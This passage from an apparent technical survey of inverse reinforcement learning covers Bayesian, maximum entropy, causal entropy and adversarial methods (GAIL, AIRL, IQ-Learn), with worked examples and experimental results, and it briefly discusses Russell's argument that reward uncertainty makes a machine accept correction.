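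A random walk's early samples depend on where it started, so PolicyWalk has to run for a while before its samples approximate the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, it comes within ε of the posterior after on the order of N² · log(1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. They note that proofs of such bounds are rare.

The theorem requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N. A walk moves quickly over a posterior with one peak but can get stuck if deep valleys separate several peaks. The proof limits the depth of the valleys, on a logarithmic scale, to b = 2αN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and its bound on the number of steps grows as e^(2b). Shrinking Rmax this way keeps b constant as the problem grows. The proof also treats Z as the same for every reward and leaves it out.

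The limit on Rmax affects the inference, although Ramachandran and Amir say it is not really a restriction because the learner can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. With α fixed, tiny rewards imply a demonstrator that acts almost at random, and raising α to compensate also raises b. Even a constant b can be large. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, b is 20 and e^(2b) is about 2 × 10^17. This is an upper bound, so the real walk may be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time.

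### Experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned by trial and error until its policy was close to optimal. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk inferred rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did, and acting on them lost substantially less value. The demonstrators were imperfect, which put Ng and Russell's method at a disadvantage because it assumes an optimal policy. But the true rewards followed a Gaussian distribution, not a uniform one, so PolicyWalk's better results did not depend on having exactly the right prior.

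For an MDP with 16 states, they also compared samples from the posterior with the actual distribution of rewards that had led to the same trajectory. The two looked very similar when the rewards of two states were plotted. In the adventure games, the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, got much less impressive results from PolicyWalk. Its success depended mostly on where the walk started. When they started it from Ng and Russell's solution, it improved on that solution consistently but only slightly, and most other starting points gave worse results. The starting point should not matter once a walk has run for long enough, so this suggests that the walk was getting stuck, although they report checking that they had drawn enough samples.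 They used a simpler sampler than the original grid walk, having found that the change made no difference.

### Learning how reliable the demonstrator is

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis made a more basic criticism of the 2007 model, calling its likelihood "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They started instead from preference elicitation, the decision-theory problem of working out from people's choices which outcomes they prefer and by how much.

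Their prior covers both the demonstrator's reward and its policy. It assigns a probability to each reward and, given that reward, to each policy the demonstrator might follow. In their experiments, the policy has the Boltzmann form with an unknown α, which has its own prior. The learner therefore infers how reliable the demonstrator is along with what it wants. Large rewards and a high α have the same effect on behaviour, but these experiments restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which helps the learner tell the two apart.

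Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran their method on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 environments for each setting. The policies it found consistently outperformed the demonstrator's own under the demonstrator's true reward. A learner can do this by treating rare actions that reduce reward as mistakes and not repeating them. PolicyWalk, Ng and Russell's method and a method based on game theory did not on average improve on the demonstrator. They blamed PolicyWalk's result on a very restrictive prior. Their own method also had an advantage because the simulated demonstrators chose actions exactly as it assumed.

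### Gaussian processes

The Ising prior links the rewards of similar states, but a person has to decide in advance what counts as similar. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to learn this from the demonstrations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It is defined by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related. Levine and colleagues used

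k(x, x′) = b · exp(−½ · Σ λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²),

where x and x′ list the features of two states and b sets the overall spread of the rewards. If λ_j is large, states that differ in feature j can have very different rewards. If it is zero, the feature has no effect. The algorithm searches for the rewards and the values of λ that are most probable given the demonstrations, with a penalty that pushes the λ of irrelevant features towards zero. Unlike a weighted sum, the resulting reward can depend on combinations of features.

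They tested it in a grid of 32 by 32 cells with scattered coloured objects. Cells near objects of one colour had a negative reward, unless they were also near an object of a second colour, in which case the reward was positive. With 16 or more demonstrations, the method consistently found rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward would produce. Methods limited to weighted sums did worse because they couldn't represent how the two colours combined to determine the reward.

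In a driving simulator, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. On the training roads, Levine and colleagues' method did only modestly better than earlier ones when the features were yes-or-no indicators, but on new roads it did much better. The earlier methods had learned rewards that worked on the training roads but did not depend on the right features. Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for methods that model the reward as a weighted sum of features, and they expected simpler methods to do about as well when good features are already available.

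Although a Gaussian process is a distribution over rewards, this algorithm returns only the most probable one. Levine and colleagues suggested that future work could use the remaining uncertainty to make a cautious policy avoid states whose rewards are uncertain, or to ask for more demonstrations in those states.

### Several rewards in one record

A demonstrator may also pursue different goals at different times. A cat that walks from the sofa to its food bowl and back is hard to explain with one fixed reward for each state. If the sofa has the highest reward, the cat should never have left, and if the bowl does, it should have stayed there.

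Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), divide the observed actions into groups and give each group a reward that is positive in one state, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else. They don't fix the number of groups in advance. Their prior over groupings is a "Chinese restaurant process", which favours a small number of groups. Each new action joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a parameter η. If η is 1 and there are already groups of six and three actions, the tenth action joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller one with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1.

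The sampler then alternates between two steps. It picks a new subgoal for each group, favouring states that would explain the group's actions. It then reassigns each action to a group, favouring large groups whose subgoals make the action likely. Michini and How consider only states the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so they can solve one planning problem per visited state at the start and none afterwards. In their tests, after an initial 15.3 seconds of planning, each round took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's method.

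In one experiment, the demonstrator made a round trip on a 20-by-20 grid, passing through three subgoals and returning to its starting point. The new method identified all three, and the starting point, as subgoals. Three methods that look for a single reward, including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ramachandran and Amir, never converged on a policy that matched the demonstrations. However, the new method ignores the order of the actions, so it finds the subgoals but not which one comes next.

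### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Russell gave uncertainty about rewards a much larger role in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which proposes three principles for building beneficial AI. As Bajgar and colleagues summarise them, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues see Bayesian IRL as a way to put these principles into practice. The prior represents the machine's initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations are the human behaviour it learns from.

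The second principle is meant to keep machines under human control. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to accept correction, because being stopped would only keep it from achieving that objective. If it is uncertain, it can treat a person's attempt to stop it as evidence that it may be doing something the person doesn't want. According to slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), such a machine would ask questions, request permission, defer to people and allow them to switch it off. These behaviours depend on the machine having a chance to learn more. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that has to settle on a policy straight away can plan with the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probability.

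The slides also give an example in which a person values paperclips at 49 cents and staples at 51 cents. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and it starts with a uniform prior over the split. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most in the first round, at $1.02, but the robot would infer that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of $46.92 over both rounds. If the person makes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The person therefore gives up two cents in the first round to teach the robot that the values are close, whereas a demonstrator in ordinary IRL simply pursues its own reward.

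### Who chooses the prior?

One objection to the Bayesian approach is that someone must choose and defend the prior over rewards. Even a uniform prior favours some behaviours over others. Suppose a cat is in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room with one cushion, and the right door leads to a room with two. The cat has to settle on one cushion, and all three are equally far away. If the rewards of the cushions have independent uniform priors, each cushion is equally likely to be the best, so the learner assigns probability two thirds to the cat going right before observing any of its behaviour.

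Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same kind of bias can arise under all three standard behavioural models. They propose other priors, which limit the values that rewards lead to instead of the rewards themselves, and which give every relevant policy equal weight. But these priors depend on the environment and the behavioural model, and a prior that is neutral in one environment may be biased in another. Lazzati and Metelli use the distribution as a mathematical tool for averaging, without claiming that anyone's reward comes from it. They still prefer averaging to the two main alternatives: choosing any one reward that fits, which is too optimistic, and preparing for the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious.

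Bayesians can reply that every method has to favour some of the rewards that fit the behaviour over others. Ng and Russell's method does this through its penalty and its cap on the size of rewards. A prior makes the preference explicit, so others can criticise it or replace it and see how the answer changes. Data also often correct a poor prior. If the cat stays in the sun for another hour, both the observer with two candidate rewards and the one with the uniform prior will be almost certain that it likes sun.

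This reply doesn't work for rewards that predict the same behaviour. Their likelihoods are equal, so the data can't change their relative plausibility under the prior. For example, the windowsill cat's original and shaped rewards lead to identical behaviour, including mistakes. If the reward for each move has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5, the original reward is about 276 times as plausible as the shaped one. With a standard deviation of 10, it is only about 4 times as plausible, and with a uniform prior between −10 and 10, the two are equally plausible. Watching the cat for longer in that room won't change these ratios, but a learner with a wide prior will at least find that its posterior still allows very different rewards for jumping onto the chair, and it can then look for evidence in another room.

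## Maximum entropy methods: a probability model with a single answer

Maximum entropy IRL also uses probabilities, but it assigns them to the demonstrator's possible trajectories and returns a single set of reward weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a year after Bayesian IRL appeared, and most neural reward learning builds on it. It is easy to mistake for a Bayesian method. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes its aim as finding "a distribution over reward functions", although the distribution in the book's equations is over trajectories.

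### Choosing among distributions that fit

Abbeel and Ng had shown that a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations earns the same reward as the demonstrator. But many policies can match those expectations, and their method gives no reason to prefer one. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, gives the example of a driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate highway and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by predicting one trip that circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges, and no highways or bridges on any other trip.

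Ziebart and colleagues make this choice using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all the distributions that fit the known facts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. Any other distribution would favour some outcomes without evidence.

Suppose a cat has three routes to the windowsill, with zero, one and two jumps, and makes half a jump per trip on average. Probabilities of 0.75 for the no-jump route and 0.25 for the two-jump route give the right average, but they imply that the cat never takes the one-jump route. The highest-entropy distribution with that average gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

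In general, let τ be a path, P(τ) its probability and φ(τ) its feature counts, meaning the total of each feature along the path. The learner maximises the entropy

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

under two constraints. The expected feature counts, Σ P(τ)φ(τ), must equal the average counts in the demonstrations, φ_D, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The standard technique is to introduce a multiplier for each constraint: here a vector w for the features and a number λ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

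−log P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all paths.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(τ) is the total reward of the path, so the multipliers serve as the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. In the cat example, w is −0.83 per jump, so each extra jump multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

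### Computing the weights

The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under this exponential formula. In an environment without chance, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so the learner can simply climb it. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest ascent, is

φ_D − Σ P(τ)φ(τ),

the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the cat's learner starts from w = 0, all three routes are equally likely and the expected number of jumps is 1. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the learner lowers w. It stops at −0.83, where the expected number of jumps is 0.5.

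The cat has only three routes, but the number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length. The learner therefore computes the expected counts without listing the paths. For trips to a known destination, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* does this in two passes:

1. In the backward pass, the destination gets a weight Z of 1. Working back from there, the weight of an action is exp(reward of the action) times the Z of the state it leads to, and the Z of a state is the sum of its actions' weights. Each state's Z then adds up exp(reward) over all paths from that state to the destination.
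2. The forward pass does the same from the starting point. It gives each state a weight Z′, which adds up exp(reward) over all paths from the start to that state.
3. The expected number of times the driver takes action a from s to s′ is Z′(s) · exp(reward of a) · Z(s′) / Z(start).

Multiplying each action's features by these numbers and adding up the results gives the expected feature counts. The learner then adjusts the weights and runs both passes again.

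### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to compare their model with the Boltzmann model of single actions, which Ramachandran and Amir had used for Bayesian IRL. A driver can take three routes from A to B, all with the same total reward. Routes 1 and 2 share the first road out of A and then split, while route 3 follows a separate road all the way. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the Boltzmann model, the two roads out of A have the same Q*, so the driver takes each with probability one half. The driver also chooses evenly at the fork, so routes 1 and 2 each have a probability of one quarter and route 3 has a probability of one half. On the way back, all three routes leave B by separate roads, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third.

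The difference comes from how the fork's value is calculated in the two models. Q* includes only the best continuation, so a fork with two good roads has no higher value than a fork with one. The backward pass adds up both continuations, which makes the shared road twice as likely as route 3.

Researchers who label sequences of words call this problem label bias. An option competes only with the alternatives at the same junction, not with paths that branched off earlier, so the best path may not be the most probable one. If route 1 is better than the other two by 0.1, the action-by-action model with β = 1 gives it a probability of 28% and gives route 3 almost 48%. Label bias can also distort the inferred reward. If drivers use all three routes equally often, a learner with this model will infer that route 3 is worse than the others by 0.69, because the model predicts that half of the drivers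 would take route 3 if the routes were equally good.

The path model is also wrong in some cases. It suits drivers who decide at each junction less well than drivers who compare whole routes before setting off. Its probabilities also depend on how the map divides up the roads. If the map shows route 1 as two nearly identical lanes, there are four paths instead of three, and the probability of route 3 falls from a third to a quarter, although the driver's real options are the same.

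Label bias comes from the likelihood, not from Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian could avoid it by putting a prior on w and using the path model as the likelihood.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the GPS positions of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per transition between segments. The 22 features measured the miles driven on each type of road and counted turns of each kind. They used a single set of weights for all drivers and destinations.

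They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, noisy or circular. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
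| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin method looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes better than all others by a clear margin, which may be impossible if the drivers are imperfect. The maximum entropy model was significantly better than all the others on every measure. It beat the action-by-action model by only about one to three percentage points in route prediction, but gave the actual routes about 2.9 times the probability on average. Both models learned a single set of weights, so the comparison is between two likelihoods and does not test whether a posterior would have been better than a point estimate.

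The companion paper added features for traffic, time of day and individual road segments, and trained on 80% of the trips. The share of trips with at least 90% matched rose to 61.0%, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route. The paper also used Bayes' rule to infer drivers' destinations. After the first fifth of a trip, the inferred destination was on average 5.8 km from the true one, compared with 7.3 km for the best rival method. The method produced a posterior over destinations but treated its single set of reward weights as certain.

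An attempt to repeat the work elsewhere exposed a problem with the original algorithm. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved that the passes printed in the first 2008 paper, which differ from those in the companion paper, compute the expected counts only approximately. On taxi data from Porto, Portugal, with about 290,000 road segments, those passes led to much worse predictions than choosing the shortest route. Their own exact version gave better predictions than both.

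Route choice is still a major application. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system as the largest published real-world use of IRL. The system learned 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### When the environment involves chance

In a road network, an action always leads to the same place. For environments where an action's outcome is random, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008 that multiplies exp(reward) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. This model is too optimistic, because a high enough reward can outweigh the low probability of reaching it. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) describe the agent in such a model as choosing the next state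 itself, subject to a penalty of log P(s′|s,a).

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe path and a risky shortcut. In a version with a cat, reaching the sill gives a reward of 1. The cat can climb up using a chair, which gives a reward of −1, or leap straight from the floor. Half of all leaps succeed and half end in a fall, which gives a reward of −100. Rewards are not discounted. The safe path has a total reward of 0 and a weight of 1. A successful leap has a weight of ½ · e¹ = 1.36, and a fall has a weight of practically zero. The model therefore predicts that the cat will leap 58% of the time and that every leap will succeed.

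This can mislead a learner. If a real cat always uses the chair, the learner cannot explain its choice by the size of the penalty for falling, because in the model the cat can always choose to land. The learner would have to conclude instead that the cat likes chairs.

Gleave and Toyer trace the error to the entropy itself. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The 2010 paper replaces it with causal entropy,

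E[ −Σ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at the time. The learner still matches feature counts, but it now searches over policies and takes the transition probabilities as given. The solution is the soft policy described earlier. With α = 1 and no discounting, its soft Q-value is

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + E[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the smooth maximum of the Q-values in the next state.

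The 2008 approximation amounts to using log E[exp(V(s′))] in place of E[V(s′)]. For the cat's leap, log E[exp(V)] is 0.31, because the good outcome dominates, while E[V] is −49.5. The causal model uses E[V], so it predicts that the cat will almost never leap. In an environment without chance, the two expressions are equal and the causal model reduces to the path model, so it also avoids label bias.

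To fit the weights, the learner works backwards from the last step to find the policy, then forwards to find how often that policy visits each state. The gradient is again the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove a guarantee that the earlier approximation lacks. If the demonstrator could be any that matches the observed feature counts, the maximum causal entropy policy gives the demonstrator's actions the highest worst-case log-probability. They tested the causal model in a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid. The agents planned a random number of steps ahead, so they did not behave exactly as either model assumed, but the causal model consistently predicted their actions better than the earlier one.

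Snoswell and colleagues nonetheless defend the path model for environments with chance. They show that, among the distributions that match the feature counts, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the environment's own transition probabilities. But one of their experiments shows a sign of the same optimism, as one would expect of a model that treats bad luck as a choice. On a small slippery grid where even the best policy reaches the goal only about 82% of the time, their learned reward stayed imperfect however many demonstrations they used. When they removed the failed attempts, the error fell to zero.

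### One reward among many

Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over behaviour, but not always a single reward. For example, adding a constant to every state's reward still changes nothing if all trips have the same number of steps. Rawat and Rust give a more extreme example, in which the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of each action's probability, reproduces any soft policy exactly. For the cat that crosses from shade to sun with probability 0.71, this reward is −0.34 for crossing and −1.24 for staying in the shade. It only restates the cat's habits, so if the patch of sun moved, a cat following this reward would keep going to the old place.

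Restricting the features can rule out such rewards, and a penalty on large weights can choose among those that remain. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for error in the measured feature counts leads to an L1 penalty, which makes the answer the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, though still a point estimate. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the maximum entropy objective resembles a Bayesian one if the learner fits a distribution over rewards and is penalized for moving it away from a prior.

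Economists derived the soft policy from different assumptions. In models that Rust developed in the 1980s, people always choose the best action, but each action's reward includes a random part that only they can see. If that part follows a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, their choices look to an observer exactly like those of the maximum causal entropy model. The observer therefore can't tell from the data whether a cat that stays in the shade has made a mistake or has a private reason, such as feeling too hot. A machine designed to help the cat would have to distinguish the two, since it should correct a mistake but respect a reason.

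The reward in this likelihood can be a non-linear function, such as a neural network, instead of a weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification from feature matching then no longer applies, but that non-linear rewards still seem to work well in practice.

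## The neural view: train a network to be the reward function

A reward built as a weighted sum of features depends on someone choosing good features. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, mention a table-tennis system whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. They also tried to write a reward by hand for a robot sliding a plate into a dish rack, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. For a robot arm, a video game played from pixels, or the world's road network, there is often no good list of features and no planner that can solve the problem exactly for every candidate reward.

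The neural approach trains a neural network to compute a reward that explains the demonstrations. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each of the network's parameters a little in the direction that improves the fit. Researchers judge the reward by the behaviour it produces. Maximum entropy IRL already had a suitable likelihood, but it computed the reward as a weighted sum and required exact passes over all the states. Researchers replaced the weighted sum in 2015 and the exact passes a year later.

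### A network in place of the weighted sum

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a network f turn the features x of a state into its reward, f(x, θ), where θ stands for all the network's parameters. Training maximises

log P(D | θ) + log P(θ).

The first term is the maximum entropy log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and the second penalises large parameters. The gradient of the first term is

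Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂f(x_s, θ)/∂θ,

where μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator visited state s and E[μ(s)] is how often the current model expects it to. The difference between the two drives learning as before, but now it changes the network's parameters, so raising the reward of one state also tends to raise the rewards of states with similar features. With a network of a single linear layer, the method is identical to the original one of Ziebart and colleagues.

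Wulfmeier and colleagues present the second term as the logarithm of a prior. Their method therefore finds the most probable set of parameters, a point estimate of the kind Choi and Kim had described.

They first tested the method on the grid of coloured objects that Levine and colleagues had used for their Gaussian process, with a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time. A tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process but then matched it. Their second test, Binaryworld, was designed to be harder. Every cell of a grid is red or blue at random, and the reward depends on the block of nine cells around the agent. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The colour of any single cell is almost no help in predicting the reward, and there are 512 possible blocks.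 With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the rewards accurately. The Gaussian process was right about some of the blocks it had encountered but inaccurate on new ones.

The network also computes rewards faster. The Gaussian process's computation time grows with the cube of the number of states it has stored, while the network's time stays the same. But Wulfmeier and colleagues still chose the features by hand, and each training step required an exact pass over every state.

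### Sampling instead of planning

A robot arm has infinitely many states, and its designers rarely know the exact transition probabilities. Finn and colleagues therefore replaced the exact passes with samples. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the probability of a trajectory τ is exp(−c(τ))/Z. The difficulty is Z, which adds up exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories. Guided cost learning estimates it from M trajectories that a policy with distribution q has produced. With N demonstrations, the loss to minimise is

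(1/N) Σ_i c(τ_i) + log [ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) ].

The first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the samples. Training lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others.

The quality of the estimate depends on q. In the earlier example, the cat's three routes to the windowsill have costs of 0, 0.83 and 1.67, and Z is 1.62. If the learner samples the three routes equally often, a single sample gives an estimate of 3.00, 1.30 or 0.57. These average to 1.62, but the learner needs many samples to get close. If the learner samples each route with the probability that the model assigns to it, every sample gives exactly 1.62.

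The best policy for sampling is thus the one that is (softly) optimal for the current cost, which is also the policy that reinforcement learning is meant to produce. Guided cost learning trains the policy and the cost together. The robot runs its current policy, and the learner adds the new trajectories to its samples, updates the cost, and improves the policy slightly for the new cost. The learner never has to solve a complete planning problem between updates.

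Finn and colleagues found that a penalty on large parameters was often not enough to restrain such a flexible cost function. They added one penalty for abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory, and another for increases in cost during a demonstration. The second suits tasks in which the robot progresses steadily towards a goal.

They tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person guided the robot's arm. It put a plate in a rack every time, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that draws its samples from a fixed distribution, never did. At pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and relative entropy IRL 10%. A simpler cost function without hidden layers failed at pouring every time.

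However, the 84.7% is the success rate of the policy that the robot learned while it was still adjusting the cost for the cup's new position. When Finn and colleagues fixed the learned cost and trained a new policy on it, the success rate fell to 34%. They suggest that on hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is fine for apprenticeship learning, but for reward learning it means the method has failed. They also tried to learn costs directly from pixels and found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed", so the robot located the cup with visual features that another network had learned beforehand.

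### Imitation without a reward

If only the policy will be used, there may be no need to learn a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) argue this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, noting that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the resulting actions anyway. Their method, GAIL, builds on feature-expectation matching but in effect uses one feature for every state-action pair. The expected discounted counts of these pairs form the policy's occupancy measure, which is unique to that policy. Ho and Ermon prove that if IRL can choose any reward without a penalty, reinforcement learning on that reward yields exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A learner can therefore try to match that measure directly.

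With limited data, an exact match would forbid every action that the demonstrations happen not to contain. GAIL uses a softer comparison, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Here the second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than from the demonstrator. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises, and the discriminator for the D that maximises,

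E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy and λ its weight. The two networks take turns, and the policy treats −log D as its reward.

The hardest of Ho and Ermon's nine tests was a simulated human body that had to learn to run, with 376 numbers describing its state and 17 controlling its joints. The demonstrator was a policy that had learned from the true reward. From 80 short trajectories, GAIL reached a score of 10,201, compared with 9,575 for the demonstrator and 1,397 for behavioural cloning. GAIL needed 75 million steps of practice in the simulator. Cloning needs no practice, and it did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task with four demonstrations.

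The discriminator gives a number to each state and action, as a reward function does, but that number measures how the learner currently differs from the demonstrator. Suppose the discriminator considers only where a cat is, and that the demonstrator spends 60% of its time in the sun while the learner spends 80%. The best discriminator gives D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57 for sun and 0.33 for shade. The rewards −log D are then 0.56 and 1.10, so shade gets the higher reward even though the demonstrator prefers sun. This corrects the learner's excess time in the sun but doesn't measure what the demonstrator wants. Once the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is constant and every policy is optimal.

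### Splitting off the shaping term

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between two networks but changed the discriminator so that a reward survives inside it. In their method, known as AIRL, D is the probability that the action came from the demonstrator, and it has the fixed form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

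where f is a network and π is the learner's current policy. The discriminator minimises the usual loss for telling two classes apart,

−E_demo[log D] − E_π[log(1 − D)],

and the policy receives log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). This is the reward f plus the entropy bonus. At the end of training D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but that now requires exp(f) to equal the demonstrator's own π(a|s). So f ends up as log π(a|s), which is not constant.

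Unfortunately, log π(a|s) is the reward that only restates the demonstrator's habits, as in Rawat and Rust's example. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks, g and h:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. They absorb the part of f that reflects where an action leads, and g keeps the reward of the state itself. After training, the learner discards h and uses g in new environments. Fu and colleagues prove that in an environment without chance, g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals the value function up to a constant, under three conditions:

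- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The network g also depends only on the current state.
- The environment links all its states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The windowsill cat meets all three conditions. Its reward depends only on whether it is on the sill. From the floor it can reach the floor or the chair, and from the chair it can reach the floor or the sill, which links all three places. The shaped reward that made the cat seem to love chairs gave 0 for staying on the floor and 9 for jumping from the floor to the chair. No function of the state alone can give both values, so g cannot represent that reward. The third condition fails if, for example, a cat has to switch between upstairs and downstairs at every step. No room leads to both an upstairs room and a downstairs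 one, so a penalty upstairs can cancel a bonus downstairs, and the learner can't determine which level the cat prefers.

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy turned the ant to face forwards and made it crawl with its two working legs. It scored 130.3, while GAIL's policy, transferred from the original ant, scored −58.8 and did not move the ant forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward transferred but worked much less well than the true one.

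The restriction on g lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and only 892 with one that could not, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator. A reward that depends only on the state cannot, for example, penalize effort. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse: if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible transition probabilities must also depend only on the state. A designer with a single environment to learn from therefore has to choose between a reward that transfers to new environments and one that can depend on the action.

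### Learning the Q-values directly

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network has to chase the other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by training a single network to output soft Q-values. The policy follows from these at once, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). So does the reward, by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

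In one version of IQ-Learn, training maximises

E_demo[ r − r²/(4k) ] − (1 − γ)·E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is the starting state and k is a positive constant. The first part favours high rewards for what the demonstrator did, with a penalty on the square of the reward to keep it from growing without limit. The second part subtracts the best score, including the entropy bonus, that any policy could get from the same reward. A reward that is high everywhere gains nothing, because it raises both parts. With a table of Q-values this objective has a single peak. A neural network loses that guarantee, but the learner still has only one objective to climb.

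IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated human body with a single demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. It also learned to play Atari games from images with 20 demonstrations, matching the demonstrator at Space Invaders and coming close at Pong and Breakout. GAIL still played these games almost at random after a million steps.

Garg and colleagues calculated rewards from the Q-values for a simulated one-legged robot, and these had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But they measured this in the original environment, and they acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on that environment's transitions, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere. So although IQ-Learn imitates better than AIRL's predecessors, it does not solve the problem that AIRL addressed.

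### A reward for every road

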